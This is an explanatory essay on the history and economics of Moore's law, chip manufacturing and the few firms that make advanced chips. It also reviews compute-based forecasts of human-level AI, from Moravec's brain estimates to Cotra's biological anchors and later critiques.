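# Moore's Law, AI Timelines and the Few Firms That Make Advanced Chips

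## What Moore's law says and how chips are made

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them wired together. Engineers kept the doubling going for about fifty years, and computing became so much cheaper that people in many fields came to count on further doublings. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), for example, have argued for decades that human-level AI must be near because computing power keeps growing. That growth now depends on the handful of companies that can still make the most advanced chips.

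### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore made the original forecast, which was about cost, while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reasoned that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. Past some point, each component gets more expensive again, because a more complicated chip has more places for a flaw, one flaw can ruin a chip, and the yield (the share of chips that work) drops. There is therefore a number of components per chip at which each one costs least. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore estimated that it had been doubling every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much over the next ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975.

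Moore based his prediction on little evidence. Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real data points on Moore's graph, from 8 components in 1962 to 64 in 1965. Moore got his figure of 65,536 components just by doubling 64 ten more times.

A decade later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, examined why chip complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines. Together these explained a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. He thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. Because this largest source of growth was nearly exhausted, he expected growth to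 slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this became the standard version of the law. He had also changed his measure, from the complexity of the chip with the cheapest components in 1965 to that of the most complex chip on the market in 1975.

### Converting growth rates

Some writers on computing quote doubling times and others quote yearly growth, so it helps to be able to move between them. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has grown by *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

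doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*

A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.41 a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.344, or about two years, which is Moore's 1975 pace. One that grows by a factor of 5 a year doubles in 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 years, a little over five months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies a quantity by about 32, and the faster rate multiplies it by nearly ten million.

The formula also accounts for a popular variant of the law with a doubling time of 18 months. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces this variant to memory chips. Every three years, their makers brought out a new generation with four times the capacity, which is equivalent to doubling it every 18 months.

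### Four quantities under one name

People who disagree about whether Moore's law still holds are often measuring different things. In a post sponsored by the toolmaker Nova, SemiAnalysis collected the views of three industry leaders. Philip Wong of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC said the law was not even slowing, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, expected to match or beat it for another decade, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it "isn't possible anymore". All three worked for companies with products to sell, but "Moore's law" also refers to at least four different quantities, which have not changed at the same rate.

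Moore's law is usually defined in terms of the number of transistors per chip. A chipmaker can raise that number by shrinking the transistors or making a bigger chip.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, so it doesn't depend on the size of the chip. For decades, each new generation of manufacturing process, which the industry calls a node, cut the smallest dimensions by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor then took up about half the area, and density about doubled. Nodes used to be named after a real length on the chip, but they no longer are. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the example of Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011, in which no important feature measured 22 nanometres. The gates (the parts that switch the current) were 26 nanometres long, and the silicon fins under them were 8 nanometres wide.

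Cost per transistor was closest to Moore's original concern. In Intel's *Press Kit* on the law, the company still folds it into the definition, with a doubling of transistors at "minimal rise in cost". Flamm splits it into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square millimetre of working silicon × square millimetres per transistor

Higher density reduces the area per transistor, but not the cost of processing a given area. According to figures Intel gave its shareholders, that processing cost rose about two and a half times between 2002 and 2014, but the area per transistor shrank so much that each transistor ended up costing roughly a tenth as much. Flamm finds the figures suspiciously smooth, more like a trend line than real averages.

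Companies that buy their manufacturing from others fared worse. According to Flamm, several complained in public that the node after 28 nanometres had raised their cost per transistor, and the graphics-chip designers Nvidia and AMD skipped it, waiting five years for the one after. These complaints and decisions are better evidence than most of the published cost curves. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported from an industry conference that Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM had traced the alarming graphs then in circulation to a single modelled report. Later estimates nevertheless also suggest that cost per transistor has stopped falling. Or-Bach, a chip executive who had predicted the stall and has a rival technology to promote, relays a 2023 statement by Google's Milind Shah that cost per transistor has been flat since 28 nanometres. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin,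 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's N5 node and will cost around $11 at its coming A16 node. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures, but a rise of that size would mean that denser chips no longer bring cheaper transistors.

Price-performance is the speed buyers get per dollar. The speed of AI chips is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts that a chip completes each second, so their price-performance is measured in FLOP/s per dollar. It depends on the transistors, how designers use them and how much the seller charges. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at about 75 per cent, so buyers pay about four times what the chips cost to produce.

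### Why chips stopped getting faster clocks

For roughly thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and each used so much less power that a chip full of them could, in principle, run no hotter than its predecessor. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM worked out the rule behind this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They proposed dividing every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ, which is typically 1.4 for one generation.

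| Quantity | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, thickness of insulation | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Voltage and current | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Time to switch | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Area of a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power a circuit uses | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². Area falls by the same factor, so power per unit area stays constant. In theory, each generation therefore offered twice as many circuits, each switching 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. The IBM group tested this by building transistors whose dimensions differed by a factor of five, and the measurements matched closely once they had rescaled the voltages and currents. Engineers now call the rule Dennard scaling.

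Dennard scaling has a flaw, which Dennard and colleagues described in the same 1974 paper. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, is lowered. The rate of that growth depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. In 1974 this looked like a problem for designers of memory chips, but thirty years of falling voltages made it a problem for all chip designers. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that supply voltage fell along with feature size from the mid-1990s until the 130-nanometre generation, then hardly changed. Designers could not lower the threshold any further without wasting too much power on leakage, and with the threshold fixed, lowering the supply voltage saved energy but made the chip slower.

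The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (its capacity to hold charge) times the square of the voltage. If a maker shrinks a chip's features by a factor of 1.4 and leaves the voltage alone, that energy falls only to 0.7 of its old value. Twice as many circuits, switching 1.4 times as often, then give off 2 × 1.4 × 0.7, or about double the heat from the same area. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, puts the physical limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts. Chips were getting close to that limit by the early 2000s. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area had grown about 30-fold even while voltages were still falling, mainly because designers had reworked processors to run faster than quicker transistors alone would have made them. There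 was no room left for more heat, so manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work. The National Research Council found that single processors, measured by clock speed, had improved about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade after. By the formula above, the doubling time went from 18 months to ten years.

Transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds levelled off. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a 2004 Pentium 4, which had about 125 million transistors, with a later processor that had eleven times as many, about 1.4 billion, but a clock only marginally faster. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) is right about the early decades, when heat that rose in step with the transistor count would have ended the trend. But the count kept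 growing for years after Dennard scaling ended, because designers gave up on faster clocks and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

Even at a constant clock speed, the same arithmetic gives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the heat, or 40% more, with each generation, unless designers save power elsewhere or leave part of the chip switched off. Extra cores also help only with work that a programmer can divide among them. Many ordinary programs are hard to divide because each step waits for the one before. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, are much easier to divide because most of their work is multiplication and addition that can be done in parallel. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others first built to draw video-game images, already did calculations in parallel.

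### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia, AMD and most other companies that sell AI processors are fabless, meaning they design chips but own no factory. Their engineers lay out the circuit with specialist software. Flamm cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that an advanced design cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million ten years later. The finished design is a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip, which a mask maker copies onto master plates called masks.

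The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC is the largest. Its factories, called fabs, start with wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon. Specialised materials companies make these by growing silicon crystals and slicing them. The wafers used for the most advanced chips are 300 millimetres across.

The next step is lithography, which prints the circuit. Workers in the early fabs shone blue light through a mask on to a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then dissolved the exposed parts to leave the pattern. Chip makers still use this method, but with shorter wavelengths of light. As McKenzie (2023) explains in *Physics World*, the smallest feature a lens can project is about 0.61 times the wavelength of the light, divided by a number that describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. With the 193-nanometre ultraviolet light that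 became standard, and a lens for which that number is 0.93, the limit is about 127 nanometres. Chip makers got well below this by exposing the same layer several times, at growing expense. For the finest layers they now use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines make this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin in a vacuum, and steer it with mirrors that are among the flattest surfaces anyone has made. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells these machines. Each costs more than $150 million and travels in 40 freight containers.

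Between exposures, other machines etch material away, lay down new films and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Kressel's *The end of Moore's Law* names Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, as the leading makers of this equipment. The fab builds the transistors first and then more than a dozen layers of metal wiring on top of them. It then tests the chips and cuts up the wafer.

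A bare processor is of little use for AI because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. In the last step, packaging, the foundry or a specialist assembly firm places the processor next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, and connects the two through a piece of silicon dense with fine wires. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's main memory chips. Bajarin notes that stacking lowers yield. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack had a 99% chance of being made correctly, more than one stack in ten would fail.

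### A trend that people keep up

Moore treated the doubling of transistor counts as a matter of economics from the start, and no law of physics makes it happen on a schedule. In 1975 he wrote that manufacturers could keep reducing defects for as long as it was profitable. Chip factories have become more expensive since then. McKenzie puts the cost of TSMC's factory for its 2-nanometre node at $33 billion, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for the plants that make 5-nanometre chips.

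Keeping the steps so regular took coordination as well as money. A new node needs new light sources, coatings, masks and machines, all from different companies, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. For a long time, the companies used Moore's forecast as their timetable. Brooks recalls that in the early days of desktop computers, a firm selling 16,384-bit memory chips knew roughly when buyers would expect the next size, four times larger, and a computer designer could plan a machine around memory that nobody sold yet.

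In the early 1990s, SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a published roadmap to make new nodes arrive sooner. It set out what each future node would require and when. The roadmap grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered suppliers and manufacturers worldwide. New nodes had been arriving every three years, but from the mid-1990s they arrived every two. Flamm calculated that this change alone would increase the yearly fall in cost per transistor from about 21% to almost 30%.

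Flamm gives the roadmap much of the credit, and the timing fits. Intel's record weakens the case slightly, because the company would have had reason to speed up with or without a shared plan. It had fallen two to three years behind the memory makers around 1990 and moved to a two-year cycle to catch up. It kept that pace until 2014, then took about five years to reach its next node. By 2020 the international roadmap was defunct. A successor under the engineering society IEEE, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, took over the forecasting. Its chairman, Paolo Gargini, expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029 and saw stacking transistors on top of one another as the only way to keep increasing density after that.

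## The argument from cheaper computing to human-level AI

Forecasters who expect human-level AI because computing keeps getting cheaper rely on three premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving at a known rate.
2. Human-level intelligence needs a quantity of computation that people can estimate.
3. Once that quantity is affordable, the software follows soon.

Therefore human-level AI should arrive near the date when affordable computing reaches the quantity in premise 2. The argument produces an AI timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) without requiring the forecaster to know how to build the AI. Premise 1 depends on the chip industry, but most of the dispute over these forecasts has been about premises 2 and 3, which concern brains and software.

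### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the classic version in the late 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A program of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

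1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The scaling step is the weakest. Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by volume, but by his own figures the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. He meant the estimate for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. He did not think 100 million MIPS could simulate a brain cell by cell, since that is only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron.

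Moravec used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one thirtieth efficient at chess. Nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

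The biggest supercomputers of 1998 already did a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to devote one to imitating a single person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. By his figures, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. The computers in AI laboratories in 1998 did around 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million would take 17.6 doublings. They would get there in 2016 at one doubling a year, in 2024 at one every 18 months, and in 2033 at one every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s, and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

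Consumer hardware arrived roughly on time. By Nvidia's specifications, the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does about 83 trillion single-precision operations a second. The RTX 5090, which followed in 2025 for about $2,000, does about 105 trillion, just over Moravec's 10¹⁴, and after inflation $2,000 in 2025 was worth about the same as $1,000 in 1998. This comparison favors Moravec, because a graphics card needs a computer around it and reaches its top speed only on work that divides into parallel steps. Ordinary desktop processors are still far below 10¹⁴. But the work of neural networks does divide into parallel steps, so the comparison is fair enough for AI.

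His forecast for AI itself was later and vaguer. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. Computers were a flood slowly rising over it. He wrote that, at the pace of the time, the water would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. His forecasts therefore allowed for a gap of two decades or more between cheap hardware and machines that match people at everything.

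### Why Moravec expected software to follow

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a preview of a book chapter, stated the third premise outright: the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence was that between 1960 and 1990 the machines AI researchers used stayed at around 1 MIPS, while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. He rated 1 MIPS as barely the brainpower of an insect. AI researchers' machines did not improve because funding shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. When budgets could fall no further, the power available to each program began to double every year, and programs could soon read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country.

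Text recognition shows the pattern on a small scale. According to Moravec, good programs for reading print appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. These programs relied on detectors that programmers had built by hand. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers passed 100 MIPS. These cases are good evidence that a shortage of computing holds AI back, but weaker evidence that human-level AI arrives soon after the shortage ends, because the tasks were all far simpler than human-level intelligence.

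### Other estimates of what a brain needs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the argument to a much larger audience. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay against the whole approach, reports Kurzweil's figures from 2001. He estimated that matching a brain would take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. The hardware did not reach it. The RTX 4090 is about 240 times too slow at single precision, and counting the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs often use would narrow the gap but not close it.

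Kurzweil also extended the curve past human level, projecting that a $1,000 computer in 2049 would have ten billion times the power of a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 why the trend would stay the same once machines could do the research. Kurzweil replied that machines doing research were exactly what would keep it on track.

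The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that AI superior to humans would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He expected hardware equal to a brain by 2025, possibly as early as 2004, and thought leading AI laboratories would have such hardware within ten years of its arrival. Unlike Moravec, he counted machines that only a well-funded laboratory could afford.

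Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. This requires scanning and computing rather than an understanding of how intelligence works, so premise 3 is easier to accept. Premise 2 becomes much harder to establish, because nobody knows how much detail is needed. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives separate estimates for different levels of detail, which AI Impacts summarises in *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Modelling the firing of the neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, modelling their electrical behaviour more fully 10²², and modelling their chemistry 10²⁵. The earliest dates at which $1 million would buy enough ordinary computers were estimated as 2042, 2068 and 2087. The first and last estimates of computing power differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. At the Moore's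 law pace of roughly one doubling every two years, that difference in detail accounts for the 45 years between their dates.

The research group AI Impacts (2015) instead estimated how fast signals pass between neurons, and then how many calculations per second a computer with the same rate of internal communication would typically perform. The result was between 9 × 10¹⁵ and about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This assumes that brains and computers have a similar ratio of calculation to communication, which the group had not investigated.

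| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up by volume (1998) | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil's figure (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Communication between neurons | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Emulation, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Emulation, fuller electrical behaviour | 10²² |
| Emulation, chemistry | 10²⁵ |

Because growth is exponential, large errors in premise 2 change the predicted date less than one might expect. If an estimate is ten times too low, the date is too early by 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years at Moore's pace. Even so, the top and bottom of the table are more than 36 doublings apart, which is over 70 years.

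### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. By 2020 the leading AI systems were large neural networks. Their main expense comes before they are run, in training, when a computer adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using a vast amount of data. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the argument around training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. She asked when some project could afford to train "transformative AI", AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

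She needed a figure for the brain first. In a companion study for the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, Joe Carlsmith had consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it, one of which was to scale up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec had done. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She added a factor of ten because human designs seemed less sophisticated than the brain, so her model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations in each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. From the usual ratio of operations to parameters in neural networks, she inferred that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute was then

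training compute = F × H × KP^α

where *F* is the number of operations per subjective second, *H* is the "effective horizon" in subjective seconds, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α are constants that she estimated from theory and experiments. The last term, KP^α, is the number of horizons' worth of data that a network of that size needs.

The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. For a network that predicts the next word, that may be about a second. For one that has to learn to run long projects, it could be years, because only the finished project shows whether the change helped. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Because the formula multiplies by the horizon, a horizon a thousand times longer means training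 takes a thousand times as much computation.

She therefore spread her bets over six "anchors". The research organisation Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
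| Genome | Brain-like speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training costs as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Some of the figures don't come from biology alone. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations by that age. Cotra's lifetime median is ten thousand times higher, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because a much lower figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, had a fair chance of being transformative.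 For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. It praises the report but expresses doubt that it should make anyone much less uncertain about the date.

The other half of the model used three terms to estimate how much computation a project could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of one million, which would take about 50 years, until around 2070. She later described this pace as slightly slower than Moore's law and slightly faster than the actual pace from 2010 to 2018. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1%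 of the GDP of the richest country. Finally, she assumed that every two to three years, algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach the same result, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

If better algorithms also halve the computing required every 2.5 years, the three trends together give 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, or a tenfold increase about every two and a half years. Cheaper hardware supplies a little under a third of that growth. Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, so once it reaches its ceiling, the model's projections depend more on hardware and algorithms.

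The model gave about an 8% chance that somebody could afford the computing for the training run before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She expected these figures to overstate the chance of human-level AI in the near term, when data or regulation might hold a project up, and to understate it in the long term, when researchers would probably have found a different route. Epoch AI notes that she also left out events from outside the field that could hamper AI development. A long interruption to the chip supply would be one such event.

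Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. In 2022 she put her median at about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason was that she now thought AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up everything after it. She also thought that long and expensive training horizons were less likely to be necessary. She corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten, but kept the assumed rate of improvement the same. Later she moved to roughly even odds by 2031 or 2032 for a milestone short of transformative AI. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development by the end of that year.

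### Can a comparison with the brain fix a date?

Yudkowsky thinks that none of these calculations helps much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. People can graph only the first. The computing required falls as knowledge grows, the computing available rises, and AI arrives when the available amount reaches the required amount. Moravec had a trend for available computing but only one estimate of the computing required, which he based on the brain. That estimate reflects what evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike an engineer's.

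Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will appear when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because we know so little about how a brain computes.

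He did think that brain-based estimates of the requirement were likely to be too high. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain can work quickly only by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can carry out a billion steps one after another in a second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one far more easily than the reverse. He concluded that engineers with enough knowledge could build a mind with less computing than a brain uses. We can't infer from this when researchers will have that knowledge.

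The history of AI methods partly supports his argument. When Moravec wrote, a chess program searched through possible moves, and nobody spent millions of times more computing on training a program than on running it. He could not anticipate the methods that made training take most of the computing. Cotra likewise could not know in 2020 what would replace the methods then in use. Yudkowsky also distrusted her median because it was 30 years away. He cited a half-joking rule by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away.

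In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report on different grounds, as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then once somebody can afford to do it, AI should arrive by that route or by a cheaper one found earlier, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky had answered a version of this argument in advance by doubting that the brute-force route would work at all. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it became. The two men therefore disagreed about whether bigger versions of existing methods would keep getting better, which experience could settle.

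Karnofsky also thought that past forecasts fit Platt's rule poorly. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had studied the same report and estimated 15 years or less. This spread answers the charge that the method always produces 30 years, but it also shows that the report left room for very different forecasts.

They also disagreed about Moravec's record. Yudkowsky presents Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a forecast of human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's estimate at the time of the brain's computing speed. Several readers objected that the forecast was about hardware. Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach this speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Elsewhere in the book, he expected machines to surpass people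 in every important way within 50 years, or by about 2038. On that reading, it is too early to call the forecast a failure, as Yudkowsky does. Karnofsky accepted a date of 2010 to 2020 for the sake of argument and still found the forecast impressive compared with the common opinion in 1988 that AI was nowhere close.

Moravec's text better supports the objectors. He did treat hardware as setting the pace, but in both 1988 and 1998 he gave separate dates for the computer and for the mind.

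### Has software followed hardware?

Supercomputers matched early estimates of the brain's computing power without producing human-level AI. *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which Bostrom wrote around 2000, put the fastest supercomputer at about 10 million MIPS, already equal to Moravec's 1988 estimate for a brain. In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's higher estimate from 1998. As Moravec had predicted, nobody used such machines to imitate a person, but researchers wouldn't have known how to anyway. In 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. Yudkowsky explains that researchers then had no standard way to improve a single model by using far more computing.

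Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, supplied one. It took off in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades earlier, and that these became competitive only once more computing was available. Progress in software had therefore depended partly on hardware, as Moravec's premise implies. Researchers then found scaling laws, regular relationships between the computing used to train a network and how well it performs, which gave them their first reason to expect that a bigger training run would produce a better network.

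A simple comparison with the brain would have predicted human-level AI too early. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than the 10²⁴ that Cotra estimates a brain performs by the age of 32, yet PaLM was well short of a human adult. Cotra had allowed for this with her factor of ten thousand. But forecasters who base such factors on how good current AI is are no longer relying on the brain alone.

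In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed the rest of Cotra's model and found that she had been about right on spending and the price of computing. He also found that progress since 2020 had come largely from bigger data centres and that the scaling laws had mostly held, which counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that networks of this kind would soon stop improving. The one notable break came in 2024, when developers began to let models use more computing while working on an answer, but Alexander did not think this amounted to a new paradigm.

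Cotra's big error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make each unit of computing about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the measured figure was about 3 times. She had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other. She based it mainly on a study of how much the computing needed to match AlexNet's old result had fallen, then adjusted it towards slower progress. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as AlexNet's.

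The forecasting analyst John Crox estimated that the forecasts therefore implied 3.6-fold yearly growth in "effective compute" (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), whereas the actual growth was 10.7-fold. The middle of Cotra's range is about twelve factors of ten above GPT-3's roughly 10²³ operations. Growth of that size would take almost 22 years at the forecast rate and under 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, he got a date of 2030.

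Alexander takes this as a success for the method, since correcting one number nearly fixes the forecast. It can equally support Yudkowsky, who had said that the growth of knowledge was the factor nobody could graph, because the correction comes from data that did not exist in 2020. Cotra had also entered the rates for prices and algorithms as single values instead of ranges, and Alexander quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

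The anchors themselves mattered less. When Alexander drops all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the result hardly changes, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel. He concedes that this may have been luck. It is still uncertain whether that anchor is right, but AI's abilities have been moving through the range it covers. The evaluation group METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate took a little over six months to double. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and quickly decided that this was much too low.

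Premise 3 has held up better since 2012 than it did in the 40 years before, though better methods have contributed nearly as much as additional computing. Their contributions are hard to separate because researchers test new methods by running them, and more computing lets them test more.

A remaining objection is that premise 1 assumes the argument's conclusion. The blogger Nostalgebraist called Cotra's model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues, because enough doublings would make even a rerun of evolution affordable. Alexander replies that human-level AI now looks likely to arrive before the trend breaks, in which case the assumption will have made little difference. This is a fair answer for anyone who expects human-level AI by the early 2030s. Later forecasts depend more on computing prices continuing to fall, and Cotra's original median required them to fall for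 another 30 years.

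## Is transistor density still doubling?

The argument's first premise depends on hardware improving at a known rate, and transistor density did so for half a century. Intel's 4004, the first commercial single-chip microprocessor, had 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres in 1971, or about 188 per square millimetre. Apple's M1, a laptop processor from late 2020, has 16 billion on about 119 square millimetres, or about 134 million per square millimetre. Density therefore rose roughly 700,000-fold in 49 years, which is 19.4 doublings, or one about every two and a half years. The leading chips in between stayed close to this trend, even though the industry changed its transistor designs and waited years for delayed EUV machines.

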